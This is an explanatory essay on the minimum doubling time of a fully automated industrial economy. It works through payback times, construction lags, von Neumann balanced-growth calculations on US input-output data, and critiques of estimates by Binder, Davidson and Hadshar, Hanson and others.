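# Minimum doubling time of industrial capital implied by plant construction times

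## What is being estimated, and under what assumptions

The minimum doubling time of industrial capital is the shortest time in which a fully automated industry could build a second industry as large as itself. Industrial capital, or the industrial base, means the factories, machines, mines, power plants and transport equipment that make physical goods, including more factories and machines. Its minimum doubling time indicates how fast physical production could expand if machines did all the work. It depends mainly on how long a working plant takes to produce its own worth in new plant, and how long new plant takes to build.

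### Why industry does not double every year now

Industry today grows far more slowly than its machinery would allow. The capacity of US factories, mines and electric and gas utilities rose by 1.2% in the year to July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). At that rate, capacity doubles in 58 years. Yet Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that US manufacturing takes only about two years to produce output worth as much as all its plant and equipment.

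Labour accounts for most of the gap. A machine-tool maker could equip a second factory with its own output, but it would also need a second workforce, which it cannot produce. One firm can hire workers from another, but the economy as a whole cannot, so additional machines add little once there are more than people can run. Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the standard account in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory: capital accumulates as output grows, labour does not, and the scarcer of the two limits output. Growth in the developed world has therefore relied on technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

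People have little reason to build factories that nobody could staff, so they use output for other things. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts consumption at about four-fifths of US output and adds that most reinvestment only replaces worn-out capital. In 2024, private investment, including housing, was 18.0% of US output (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Shares of gross domestic product*, 2026). Wear and obsolescence of private capital equaled 13.8% of gross domestic income, which is the same total counted from the income side (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Shares of gross domestic income*, 2025). So more than three-quarters of private investment only offset this loss. Even within industry, consumer goods make up 28% of the Federal Reserve's production index by weight, and business equipment only 9%.

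Low saving does not explain all of this. If Americans saved twice as much and spent the money on machine tools, there would be no more people to operate them than there are now. There is also no general shortage of machines, since US industry ran at 76.3% of its capacity in July 2026.

### What full automation changes

Full automation is the assumption that machines can do every mental and physical task that production requires. The workers are then robots and the computer chips that control them, so industry can make more workers along with everything else it produces.

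The machines need not be expensive either. Binder gives the example of a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work in a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Many of the machines would look nothing like people. Binder has in mind robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. The assumption covers only the work that goes into physical production: mining, construction, machining, assembly, and the planning and management behind them. How fast such an industry could grow does not depend on whether a machine could replace a doctor or a babysitter.

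The arithmetic of growth then becomes very simple. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, *A* is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, *s* is the share of output that goes back into building machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. The stock of machines grows at the rate

*g* = *sA* − *d*

and the number of human workers does not appear in it. Take a machine that can build one copy of itself a year, and let a tenth of all machines wear out annually. If all output goes into new machines, the stock grows at a rate of 0.9 per year and doubles in a little over nine months. If only a fifth does, roughly the investment share of the US economy today, the rate drops to 0.1 and a doubling takes seven years.

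Automation removes the obstacle that made heavy reinvestment pointless, but fast growth still requires that reinvestment to happen. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) makes the same distinction between machines that can technically replicate themselves and machines whose income pays for further automation. Estimates of the *minimum* doubling time assume *s* = 1, meaning that everything the industry makes goes into more industry, though no real economy would reinvest quite that much.

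Binder's baseline also leaves out any new technology beyond automation itself. An economy that can build its workers can grow without new ideas, by making more copies of what it already has. Economists usually hold that a country at the technological frontier needs new ideas to grow, but they assume a given workforce. Full automation may never come, or may come with gaps, and economists such as Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect the tasks that machines do badly to limit the gains from automating the others.

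### The quantities, in one small example

In a hypothetical example, a plant costs $100 million and makes everything needed to build another plant of the same kind. Once running, it produces output worth $100 million a year after the cost of materials and power. We ignore wear for now.

The *payback time* of this plant, the time in which working capital produces output worth as much as itself, is one year. Its inverse, *a*, is the amount of new capital that a unit of working capital yields per year, so here *a* is 1.

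Its *build time*, *T*, is also one year. Build time is the calendar time from the start of construction to the first regular output, so it includes commissioning, the weeks or months of testing and tuning after the builders finish.

The *construction lag*, *L*, is the average time between committing a unit of capital to a project and the start of production. It is shorter than the build time because spending is spread over the construction period. If a plant takes a year to build and spending is even, the first capital committed is tied up for twelve months, the last for almost no time, and the average is six months. Binder halves the build time in the same way in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which gives the full calculation behind the shorter essay. There, a factory that takes six months to build ties up each unit of capital for about three months on average.

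If a plant takes one year to build and one year to earn the price of another, an industry with thousands of them can double in less than two years, because it spends its earnings as they come in and always has new plants at every stage of construction. Doubling would take two years for an owner with a single plant who saves the whole price of a second before starting to build it.

Suppose first that a plant could start work the moment somebody paid for it. The *growth rate*, *g*, would then equal *a*, or 1 per year. The *doubling time* is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by *g*, which gives 8.3 months. This is shorter than the payback time because capital added early in the year produces more capital during the rest of it.

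With the six-month lag restored, the growth rate falls to 0.70 per year and the doubling time rises to 11.8 months. One can check the growth rate without solving an equation. An industry growing at 0.70 per year had 70% of its current working capital six months ago. The capital entering service today came from that smaller industry's output, so it arrives at 0.70 times the rate that today's industry could support. Since *a* is 1, capital grows at 0.70 per year, as assumed.

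Payback time and construction lag thus limit growth separately, and shortening one does not remove the limit set by the other. If builders could put up a plant instantly, this industry's doubling time would fall only from 11.8 months to 8.3, because each plant would still need a year to produce its own worth.

### Three questions about growth

The question "How fast could an automated economy grow?" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions.

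**The fastest steady growth of an economy arranged for growth.** This estimate assumes that the economy already has steelworks, machine shops and power stations in the proportions that expansion requires. Every sector then grows at the same rate, and all output goes back into production. The highest such rate is called the maximum balanced growth rate, or the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. In Binder's calculation, an economy growing this way makes far more machinery and metal than the United States does now, and few consumer goods and services. The rate is a ceiling and doesn't show how likely any economy is to come near it. Grilo (2026), in a note on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes this criticism of Binder's work as a whole, arguing that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely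 one is.

Starting from today's capital stock, the United States could not immediately grow at the maximum rate. It has plenty of shops and offices, but almost no autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them, so it would first have to change its mix of capital. Binder models this change in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) and finds that energy production, a fair proxy for the size of the economy, could double within about four years of full automation. The second doubling would take roughly half as long as the first.

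This question is easily confused with the one about steady growth, as an exchange under Part 1 shows. A reader suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, since chip production is hard to double every year. Binder replied that Part 1 concerned an economy already optimized to grow fast, where chips are a small part of the capital and a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times. The reader was not convinced that more spending could offset long lead times in so complex an industry, which was the point in dispute. The objection is stronger when applied to growth from today's capital stock, and Binder allowed that in that case a chip shortage might be hidden within one of the model's broader sectors.

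Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services at market prices, and statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If machinery accounts for a tenth of spending and its output doubles, measured GDP rises by about a tenth. If the price of machines also halves, as one might expect when machines make them, machinery still accounts for a tenth of spending, and its next doubling again adds only a tenth. Binder counts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, because the conversion would depend on prices that the growth itself would change greatly.

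Consumption can lag behind in the same way. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines reproduce without human help but consumer goods still require human labour. If capital and labour each keep a constant share of the income from making those goods, consumption grows at capital's share times the growth rate of capital. With a capital share of one-third, consumption would double every three years if the stock of machines doubled every year. If machines replace labour less easily than that, consumption grows only as fast as technology raises human productivity, however many machines there are. So a forecast of modest GDP growth does not by itself contradict a physical doubling time of a year.

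Nearly every step in estimating the minimum doubling time concerns steady growth. These steps are calculating payback, measuring build times and judging how far automation could shorten them, combining sectors with different lead times, redesigning production, and finding the limit set by energy. Turning the maximum rate into a forecast also requires today's starting stock. The effect on GDP is part of the forecast too, and estimating it from a physical doubling time takes further assumptions about prices and consumption.

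Published estimates of the doubling time with present production methods range from about one to two years, with the longer ones allowing for some consumption. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) estimates four to eight months for production redesigned around cheap machine labour. For production near physical limits, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) finds that energy supply alone would permit a doubling in ten days to a month, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks by analogy with how fast small animals breed.

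## Make a first estimate from build time or payback time

There are two quick ways to estimate the doubling time. One assumes that industry doubles in the time it takes to build a factory. The other divides the value of industry's capital by the value of its annual output. Neither needs much data, and the resulting estimates range from a few weeks to a few years.

### Build time as doubling time

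If every factory spends its time building one more, the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), put the lead time for power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permit delays. Their fastest example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which by their count took ten months. In their toy example, three-quarters of all automated factories spend two years making copies of themselves while the rest make other goods, so the stock grows by a factor of 1.75 in that time and doubles in about two and a half years.

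Estimating from build time alone ignores how much a factory produces. A plant that takes a year to build might earn back its price in three months or in five years. If spending is even over the construction period, as in the earlier example, an industry of plants with a three-month payback would double in about five months, less than half the time it takes to build one plant. This is possible because the industry would have about four plants under construction for every one operating. With a five-year payback, doubling would take almost four years.

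Build time matches doubling time only if a plant earns back its price in about the time it takes to build. The two-year example therefore assumes that a factory's output over two years is just enough to make another factory.

### Capital divided by yearly output

Davidson and Hadshar start from output instead. In the official data they use, US manufacturing had value added (sales minus the cost of materials, energy and other purchases) of $2.6 trillion in 2022 and physical capital of $5.4 trillion. They give both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, but it doesn't affect the ratio. Dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years, which they round to two and treat as a first estimate of the doubling time.

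But 2.1 years is the payback time, which would equal the doubling time only if manufacturers saved their output until they could pay for a complete second set of plants. If they reinvest at the end of the first year, they begin the second with $8.0 trillion of capital, which produces $3.9 trillion rather than $2.6 trillion, and they end it with $11.9 trillion, more than double the original $5.4 trillion. If they reinvest continuously, capital grows at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and doubles in 1.4 years. In this continuous case, with no wear and no construction lag, doubling time is 0.693 times payback time, or nearly a third shorter.

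Depreciation and construction lag lengthen the doubling time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts depreciation at 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. If manufacturing capital loses 8% a year on average, the doubling time rises from 1.4 years to 1.7, and a six-month construction lag raises it further to 2.1. The original estimate of two years is about right, but only because the overestimate from ignoring compounding nearly cancels the underestimate from ignoring depreciation and lag.

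Davidson and Hadshar make different corrections, for construction time and wages. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster might cost more, but Davidson and Hadshar consider this a small factor because determined builders have finished in under a year. Wages matter more because they are very roughly half the cost of producing capital. If half of value added still had to go to labour, payback would take more than four years. They expect robots to cost less than workers, and running factories day and night to more than make up for the remaining cost.

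They get from two years to one by assuming a gain in productivity. They suppose that putting very capable AI in charge of the plants could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which gives six months to a year. The best manual workers produce up to about twice as much as the average worker in the same firm, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Multiplying these ratios would give a factor of six, which they reduce to two to four because new factories are hard to make quickly.

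The one-year figure therefore requires AI managers to get at least twice as much out of the same equipment as people do now. Part of the evidence for that concerns output per person, and output per machine need not rise as much. A better welder finishes more joints an hour with the same torch, but a curing oven takes the same time whoever runs it.

### A robot that earns its own price

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a humanoid robot that can do any physical job, including building more robots like itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot could work three times as many hours and, under good direction, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots now cost $30,000 to $150,000. At $100,000, the imagined robot would pay for itself in five months.

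MacAskill and Moorhouse do nearly the same calculation. Their robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year, works five times as many hours, and costs $25,000 a year in electricity, computing and upkeep. It too pays for itself in less than six months.

| Estimate | Capital | Output per year | Payback time | Doubling time with continuous reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, US manufacturing | $5.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 25 months | 17 months |
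| Davidson and Hadshar, robot | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robot | $100,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the robot example to show how fast growth could be if factory construction were *not* a bottleneck, and the two-year factory example to show what happens if it is. They don't choose between the two, and conclude that output could double "every few years or even months". They consider the robot figure conservative because investors would add outside money, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings could fund. The limit would then be how fast robot factories could produce robots, and construction time would matter again once the existing factories were at full capacity.

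Davidson and Hadshar take this more seriously and reject five months as too simple, mainly because today's price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost. An owner who recovers that cost over ten years can spread it across ten years of robots. If the number of robots is to double in a year, revenue from the robots must cover new factory space within a year, so the plant cost in each robot rises tenfold. For a two-year doubling, it rises fivefold.

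How much this matters depends on what share of the robot's price plant accounts for, which they do not estimate. Under their rule, the doubling time is about ten months if plant accounts for a tenth of the price, and two years if it accounts for all of it.

They also argue that hurried building is expensive. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and they think a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks, about fifty times faster. That requirement seems too strict. In the earlier example, plants that took a year to build and a year to pay back doubled in about a year. Similarly, plants that took five months for each would double in about five months. Builders would have to work two to five times faster than now, which would still be difficult but is far less than a fiftyfold speedup.

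With these two corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years. They then suppose that half the cost of building a robot comes from human mental work, which AI would do for almost nothing, and their estimate falls to "about 1 year or less". They give this estimate less weight than the one from manufacturing data.

In their appendix, they nonetheless conclude that the initial doubling time is "on the order of a few years". This doesn't fit the rest of the paper. A table in the same appendix gives about one year for both methods, the next calculation there starts from one year again, and the figure in the summary of the Davidson and Hadshar forum post is "about once per year". The conclusion also doesn't follow from the points just before it, that people would help to build the first robots and that existing factories could switch to making them, because they offer these as reasons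 to expect the shorter end of their range. One year is best read as their estimate, though they call the paper a rough research note.

They also cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years. But those industries were small and could draw materials, workers and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which an industrial base doubling as a whole could not do.

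### Factories that make workers

The economist Robin Hanson made the general argument earlier and with a much shorter doubling time. His *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that only the supply of workers holds growth back. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy could double every month or so. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* formally models this replacement of workers, with computers at first raising wages by making workers more useful and later lowering them by taking over most jobs.

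Hanson reasons about labour in the same way as Binder and as Davidson and Hadshar, but uses a different figure for factories and gives no source for it. US manufacturing as a whole takes about two years to produce its own worth.

A single industry could plausibly do its share of the work in weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how long each sector would need to make all of its own product that goes into copying that sector, including what its suppliers use. Machine shops would need 19 days, and makers of machine tools 29 days. Even oil and gas extraction, the slowest sector listed under current technology, would need about six weeks. But the same calculation gives the whole economy a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year, a doubling time of seven months, even with factories running at emergency levels.

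The gap arises because a machine shop can make the machined parts for a second shop in 19 days, but the second shop also needs steel, wiring, a building and a power supply. The industries that provide these have to expand at the same time, and each needs products from the others. Hanson's argument applies the machine shop's 19-day figure to all of these industries together.

Hanson also makes a historical argument for very fast doubling in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of that size would cut today's 15-year doubling time to "a week to a month", in Hanson's words, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. Two past transitions are weak evidence for a third, and no evidence of how quickly a factory can make another factory.

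In the same essay, Hanson estimates that building machine workers as fast as they are needed could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", which would cut the doubling time to between four and eight years. In his account, the rest of the acceleration comes from cheaper computers and faster innovation, so replacing workers alone would not produce anything close to monthly doubling.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, dismissed the whole range in a post for Econlib (2016), predicting that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month. He cited "political, economic, technological, and social bottlenecks" but didn't name a specific one. In a comment, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck couldn't be doubled in a year, however much technology improved.

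Political and social obstacles affect a forecast but not the minimum doubling time. A technological bottleneck would change the minimum, but Caplan would need to identify one. He also objects that Hanson lacks the evidence such an extraordinary claim requires, which is a fair criticism of the factory figure.

### Are prices a fair measure?

Payback time is one sum of money divided by another, but copying a factory takes steel, machining and electricity. Whether this difference matters depends on what the factory makes.

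Suppose a plant consists of $100 million worth of machines and makes $100 million worth of the same machines each year. Its payback time is one year. If the price of these machines halves, the plant and its output both lose half their value, and payback still takes a year. Now suppose the plant makes $100 million worth of cars a year instead. If the price of the machines halves and the price of the cars stays the same, payback time drops to six months, although neither the plant nor its yearly output has physically changed.

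The robot estimates have this problem in an extreme form. A robot produces labour, and a year of that labour would sell for $240,000 while human workers are scarce. If robots became common enough to push the price of labour down to a tenth of its present level, the same robot would earn $24,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would take more than four years to pay for itself instead of five months. The short payback time is a good reason to expect investors to buy the first robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast an industry already full of robots could grow.

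US manufacturing falls between the machine plant and the car plant. Some of its output is machinery, but much of it is food, medicine and fuel. Counting all of it as potential capital requires assuming that factories making lathes would yield as much value per dollar of plant as factories making breakfast cereal. Profits can also inflate output figures without any extra machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* leaves Ireland out of the median when it repeats its growth calculation for other rich countries, because multinational firms book profits in Ireland that their plants there did not produce.

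The capital figures also have faults, which tend to make payback look too short. Official statistics mark down a press as it ages, even if it stamps as many parts as a new one, but a copy of the factory would need a new press at full price. Firms also rely on roads, water systems and public power stations that they do not own. Adding these raises the US capital stock in *Part 1* from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

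Prices also reflect what delay costs at today's interest rates. At 5% interest, a two-year construction lag adds about 10% to the cost of a plant, but in an industry that doubles every year, the same lag means missing two doublings.

Money figures can still be useful. Binder argues that they closely follow physical quantities when the accounts are detailed enough, and there is some evidence for this. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

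Energy payback time can be used to check estimates based on prices. Today's large solar installations take about a year to deliver as much energy as was used to make their panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* uses dollar accounts to estimate a payback time of 1.6 years for a power sector that runs on solar. The two figures are close enough to suggest that relying on prices has not made the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

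Keeping industries separate in the calculation removes most of the difficulty with prices. If steel doubles in price, the recorded output of steelworks doubles, and so does the recorded steel use of every industry that buys from them. The maximum growth rate stays the same as long as each industry still needs the same physical inputs, although a single ratio for all of manufacturing would change.

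## Calculate the payback limit for a whole economy

Keeping industries separate in the calculation requires data on how much each industry buys from the others, and how much plant it needs, per unit of output. Official statistics provide both. A made-up economy with two industries is enough to show how to combine them.

### Two industries

Machine shops make machines, and materials plants make the steel, plastic and other materials that go into them. Both use the same kind of all-purpose machine. In a shop, each machine makes one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of materials. In a materials plant, each machine makes 20 tonnes of materials a year. We assume for now that nothing wears out.

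A shop that bought its materials from outside would make as many machines as it contains in one year, so its payback time would be one year. Inside this economy, every machine in a shop needs half a machine in a materials plant to keep it supplied. So 1,000 machines in shops need 500 in materials plants, and these 1,500 machines make 1,000 new ones a year. The payback time of the whole economy is therefore 1.5 years. Its capital grows at 1,000/1,500, or 0.67 per year, and doubles in 12.5 months.

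Any other split gives slower growth. With 750 machines in each industry, the shops make only 750 new ones, half the materials go unused, and the growth rate is 0.5. With 1,200 machines in shops and 300 in materials plants, there is only enough material for 600 new machines, and the growth rate is 0.4. The two-to-one split can be maintained by sending two-thirds of the new machines to shops and one-third to materials plants. Both industries then grow at the same rate, which is the maximum balanced growth rate.

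If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 150 of the 1,000 new ones only replace losses, so the growth rate falls to 0.57 per year and doubling takes nearly 15 months.

### The general equation

A real economy has hundreds of industries and many kinds of capital, but the bookkeeping is the same. Let *x* be the list of what every industry produces in a year. If nobody consumes anything, all of it has one of three uses:

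*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

*A* was a single number in Trammell and Korinek's formula, but here it is a table of current inputs, which are what each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the 10 tonnes of materials in a machine. *K* holds the capital requirements, which are the stock of each kind of equipment and building an industry needs per unit of yearly output. In the example, these are one machine for each machine made per year and a twentieth of a machine for each tonne of materials made per year. *D* holds the yearly replacement of worn-out capital. The last term, *gKx*, is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the rate *g*. Without the wear term, the equation is the standard balanced-growth form of Wassily Leontief's model, as Kogelschatz sets it out in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*.

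Solving the equation gives both the growth rate and the proportions of the industries. This is an eigenvalue problem. The economy can grow in balance only if everything it must produce to build the plant for its yearly outputs, including suppliers' materials, is in the same proportions as those outputs. For yearly outputs of 1 machine and 10 tonnes of material, the plant is 1.5 machines, which take 15 tonnes to make, so both quantities are 1.5 times the original outputs. For 1 machine and 20 tonnes, the plant is 2 machines, which take 20 tonnes to make. The proportions have changed, so this economy could not grow in balance.

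A list that keeps its proportions after the calculation is an eigenvector, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 1.5 years, which is the payback time of the whole economy. The growth rate before wear is one divided by that time. With hundreds of industries, a computer can find the answer by repeating the calculation on each result until the proportions stop changing. QuantEcon's lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* has working code for this kind of problem.

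The usual proof that a balanced solution exists, with positive output in every industry, assumes that every industry is linked to every other, at least through a chain of suppliers. Real tables have gaps because factories don't need some products, such as breakfast cereal. Szyld (1985), in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, drops that assumption and shows that a solution exists if each sector depends on all the others for either current inputs or capital, and may exist even if some don't. An industry that supplies nothing to expansion can also have an output of zero.

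### What von Neumann assumed

The idea of a maximum growth rate comes from von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first read at Princeton in 1932. In the model, an economy makes goods out of other goods, and doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. Workers consume only necessities, and everything else goes back into production. Labour and natural resources can expand without limit.

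Unlimited labour was an odd assumption in 1932, but full automation would come close to supplying it. The assumption of unlimited resources is still a problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called the paper "not very good economics". Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, reject that verdict but agree that the model, which is about what an economy can reproduce, leaves out scarcity. Reproduction is the right subject for machines that make machines, and one can add scarcity to the model by making mines more expensive.

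Von Neumann's model also allows several ways of making each good. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes the task as finding the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed its input, using whichever processes allow it. An input-output table has only one recipe per industry, so the growth rate calculated from it can be lower than von Neumann's maximum for the same technology, but not higher.

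His main result was that the growth rate equals the interest rate. Suppose that in the two-industry economy, again without wear, a tonne of materials costs one-thirtieth as much as a machine. For every machine it makes, a shop spends a third of the machine's value on materials and keeps two-thirds. A materials plant sells 20 tonnes, also worth two-thirds of a machine. Both earn 67% a year on their capital, the same as the growth rate.

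At those prices, dividing capital by yearly earnings gives 1.5 years in both industries, and the quick payback estimate from manufacturing data would have been exact. Actual prices come from an economy with far lower returns and far slower growth, so the ratio differs between industries and no single industry's ratio is correct.

### Growth rates from US data

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* solves the equation for the United States, with the economy divided into 398 sectors. Binder takes current inputs from the 2017 input-output tables, the latest detailed ones, and figures for capital and wear from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Binder also assigns public roads, water systems and power plants to the industries that use them.

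If labour is free and plants run as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 per year and the economy doubles in about 14 months. Running plants for longer hours raises the growth rate. A press that runs twice the hours stamps twice the parts, so the capital needed per part halves, but each part still takes the same amount of steel. Higher utilisation therefore reduces *K* in the equation but does not change *A*.

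The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could make at full capacity on their existing shifts, and how much in an emergency with no limit on hours. Binder uses both answers and adds a theoretical maximum at which production never stops. This table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing priced in | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
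|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity on existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| All 168 hours a week, no downtime | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools and do repairs faster than people, but ovens would still have to cool and cutters would still go blunt. Growth plus wear should rise roughly in line with running time, so the last row implies getting more than one and a half times as much out of the same equipment as the row above it. Part of that difference probably comes from construction, where crews now work about 40 hours a week. A building site running nonstop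 is harder to picture than a rolling mill doing so, so the round-the-clock row seems safer to use.

### The cost of replacing workers

The second column of rates treats workers as something industry has to build. Binder adds two sectors, one making robots and one running data centers. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees paid $70,000 each, so an industry needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar it used to pay in manual wages.

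All the work, manual or not, also needs computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply, and Binder assumes that it replaces 130 workers. This number relies on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. The server performs 30 times as many and runs continuously, while an employee works about 2,000 hours a year.

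At these prices, replacing labour barely slows growth. With plants running round the clock, the growth rate falls from 0.85 to 0.79, which lengthens the doubling time by less than a month. Making robots takes up 1.4% of output, and data centers take up 0.5%.

Tenfold costs have a much larger effect, cutting the rate to 0.46 and lengthening the doubling time to 18 months. In the shorter essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with a fall of more than 40%. Costs that high are plausible. *Part 1* puts humanoid robots at low hundreds of thousands of dollars today, though Davidson and Hadshar's range is lower, and the $30,000 figure depends on making as many robots as we now make cars. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000, so ten times the central estimate is well inside it. Replying to a reader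 as djbinder, Binder allowed that computing at a thousand times the assumed cost could slow growth a lot, but did not expect costs to stay that high for long.

### Which industries grow

Six sectors that now make up about a tenth of US output would make up more than three-fifths of output in this economy, with labour replacement at the central cost.

| Sector | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
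|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The shares are at today's prices, which such a change would alter, so the increases are more informative than the percentages. Machinery grows sixteenfold relative to the rest of the economy and primary metals elevenfold. The table also shows which data errors would most affect the calculated growth rate. If the statistics understate the plant needed to make machinery or put up buildings, the calculated rate is too high, while a similar error for hospitals would make almost no difference.

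### Other countries

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with only 45 sectors. The average growth rate is 0.54 per year, a doubling time of about 15 months. This average excludes Ireland, and it excludes the United Kingdom because of faulty capital data. Germany is slowest at 0.39 and France fastest at 0.68. The comparison does not include China, the largest manufacturer.

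The United States rate is 0.54 on this coarser data, compared with 0.61 with 398 sectors, and Binder expects finer tables to raise the other countries' rates by a similar factor. The agreement between countries makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to American industry. It is weaker evidence that the result is correct, because all the national figures use the same kind of accounts and the same assumptions, so any error in these would affect them all.

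### Ore, oil and electricity

The calculation so far assumes that extracting a tonne of copper or oil would take as much capital in an economy ten times the size as it does today. Binder tests this assumption by raising the capital needs of mines and wells, starting from the rate of 0.79.

For metals, the effect is small. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of capital means mining about as much again. That would push mines from ore with about 0.5% copper to ore with 0.37%. Miners would have to process more rock for each tonne of metal, which would take about 1.4 times as much capital. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain only 0.15% copper, and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much capital as today. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only to 0.75. With realistic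 multiples for all metals, Binder estimates that it would fall by about 0.02.

Copper ore is finite, though. Below about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains and is dispersed in ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it rises by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000. An economy growing at 0.79 per year becomes ten times larger in less than three years, so it would approach this barrier quickly. Aluminum is far more abundant and could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the conductors would be bulkier.

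Oil is the more serious constraint. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock like today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, which leaves too little for the next doubling. If oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital, the growth rate falls to 0.58, and at ten times it falls to 0.41. The essay is therefore right about metals, but not about oil and gas, when it says that even large cost increases do little harm because mining is only about 1% of output. Gas would last longer, and coal longer still, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

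An all-electric economy avoids the shortage but grows more slowly. At projected 2030 costs, Binder finds a rate of 0.50 with nuclear power, a doubling time of about 17 months, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, a doubling time of about 18 months. Four hours of storage would not last a night, so the solar figure may be too high. Wind alone would allow 0.65, but that figure leaves out the storage or backup it would need.

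The summary of *Part 1* is more optimistic. It gives a rate of 0.70, using a doubling of mining and fuel costs to represent both poorer ores and a renewable grid. The paper's own model of a solar grid with storage gives a rate about a third lower. Unless production methods improve, the electric figures are the better guide for growth that has to continue past the first doubling or two.

### Which way the errors run

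Official figures value ageing equipment below its price when new, which probably makes the calculated doubling time too short. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all machines are less than a year old and have just been built at full cost. However, young machines seldom need replacing, so the allowance for wear is too large if they work as well as new until they fail. At 8% wear a year, this offsets the written-down values only if they are no more than about a tenth below the price of new equipment, and the real gap is likely to be larger. The capital table also covers only equipment and structures, so it leaves out the stocks of parts and half-finished goods that every factory has to hold.

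Binder's main figures do not include any extra wear from running machines day and night, but the effect is small. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points with round-the-clock running and by about 9 points with no downtime at all. Either way, doubling would take less than two weeks longer. Some recorded depreciation is obsolescence rather than wear, and would not occur if technology stood still.

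Using average plants and fixed recipes biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The data mix old mills with new ones and good managers with bad, while an industry copying itself would copy its best plants where it could. Some of the best plants owe their results to a good site or an unusual product, which copies would not share. The recipes come from factories designed around human workers and their wages, and other designs would suit cheap machine labour better. The recipes also include purchases that an industry could drop to grow faster, such as the advertising that Binder's data centers keep buying.

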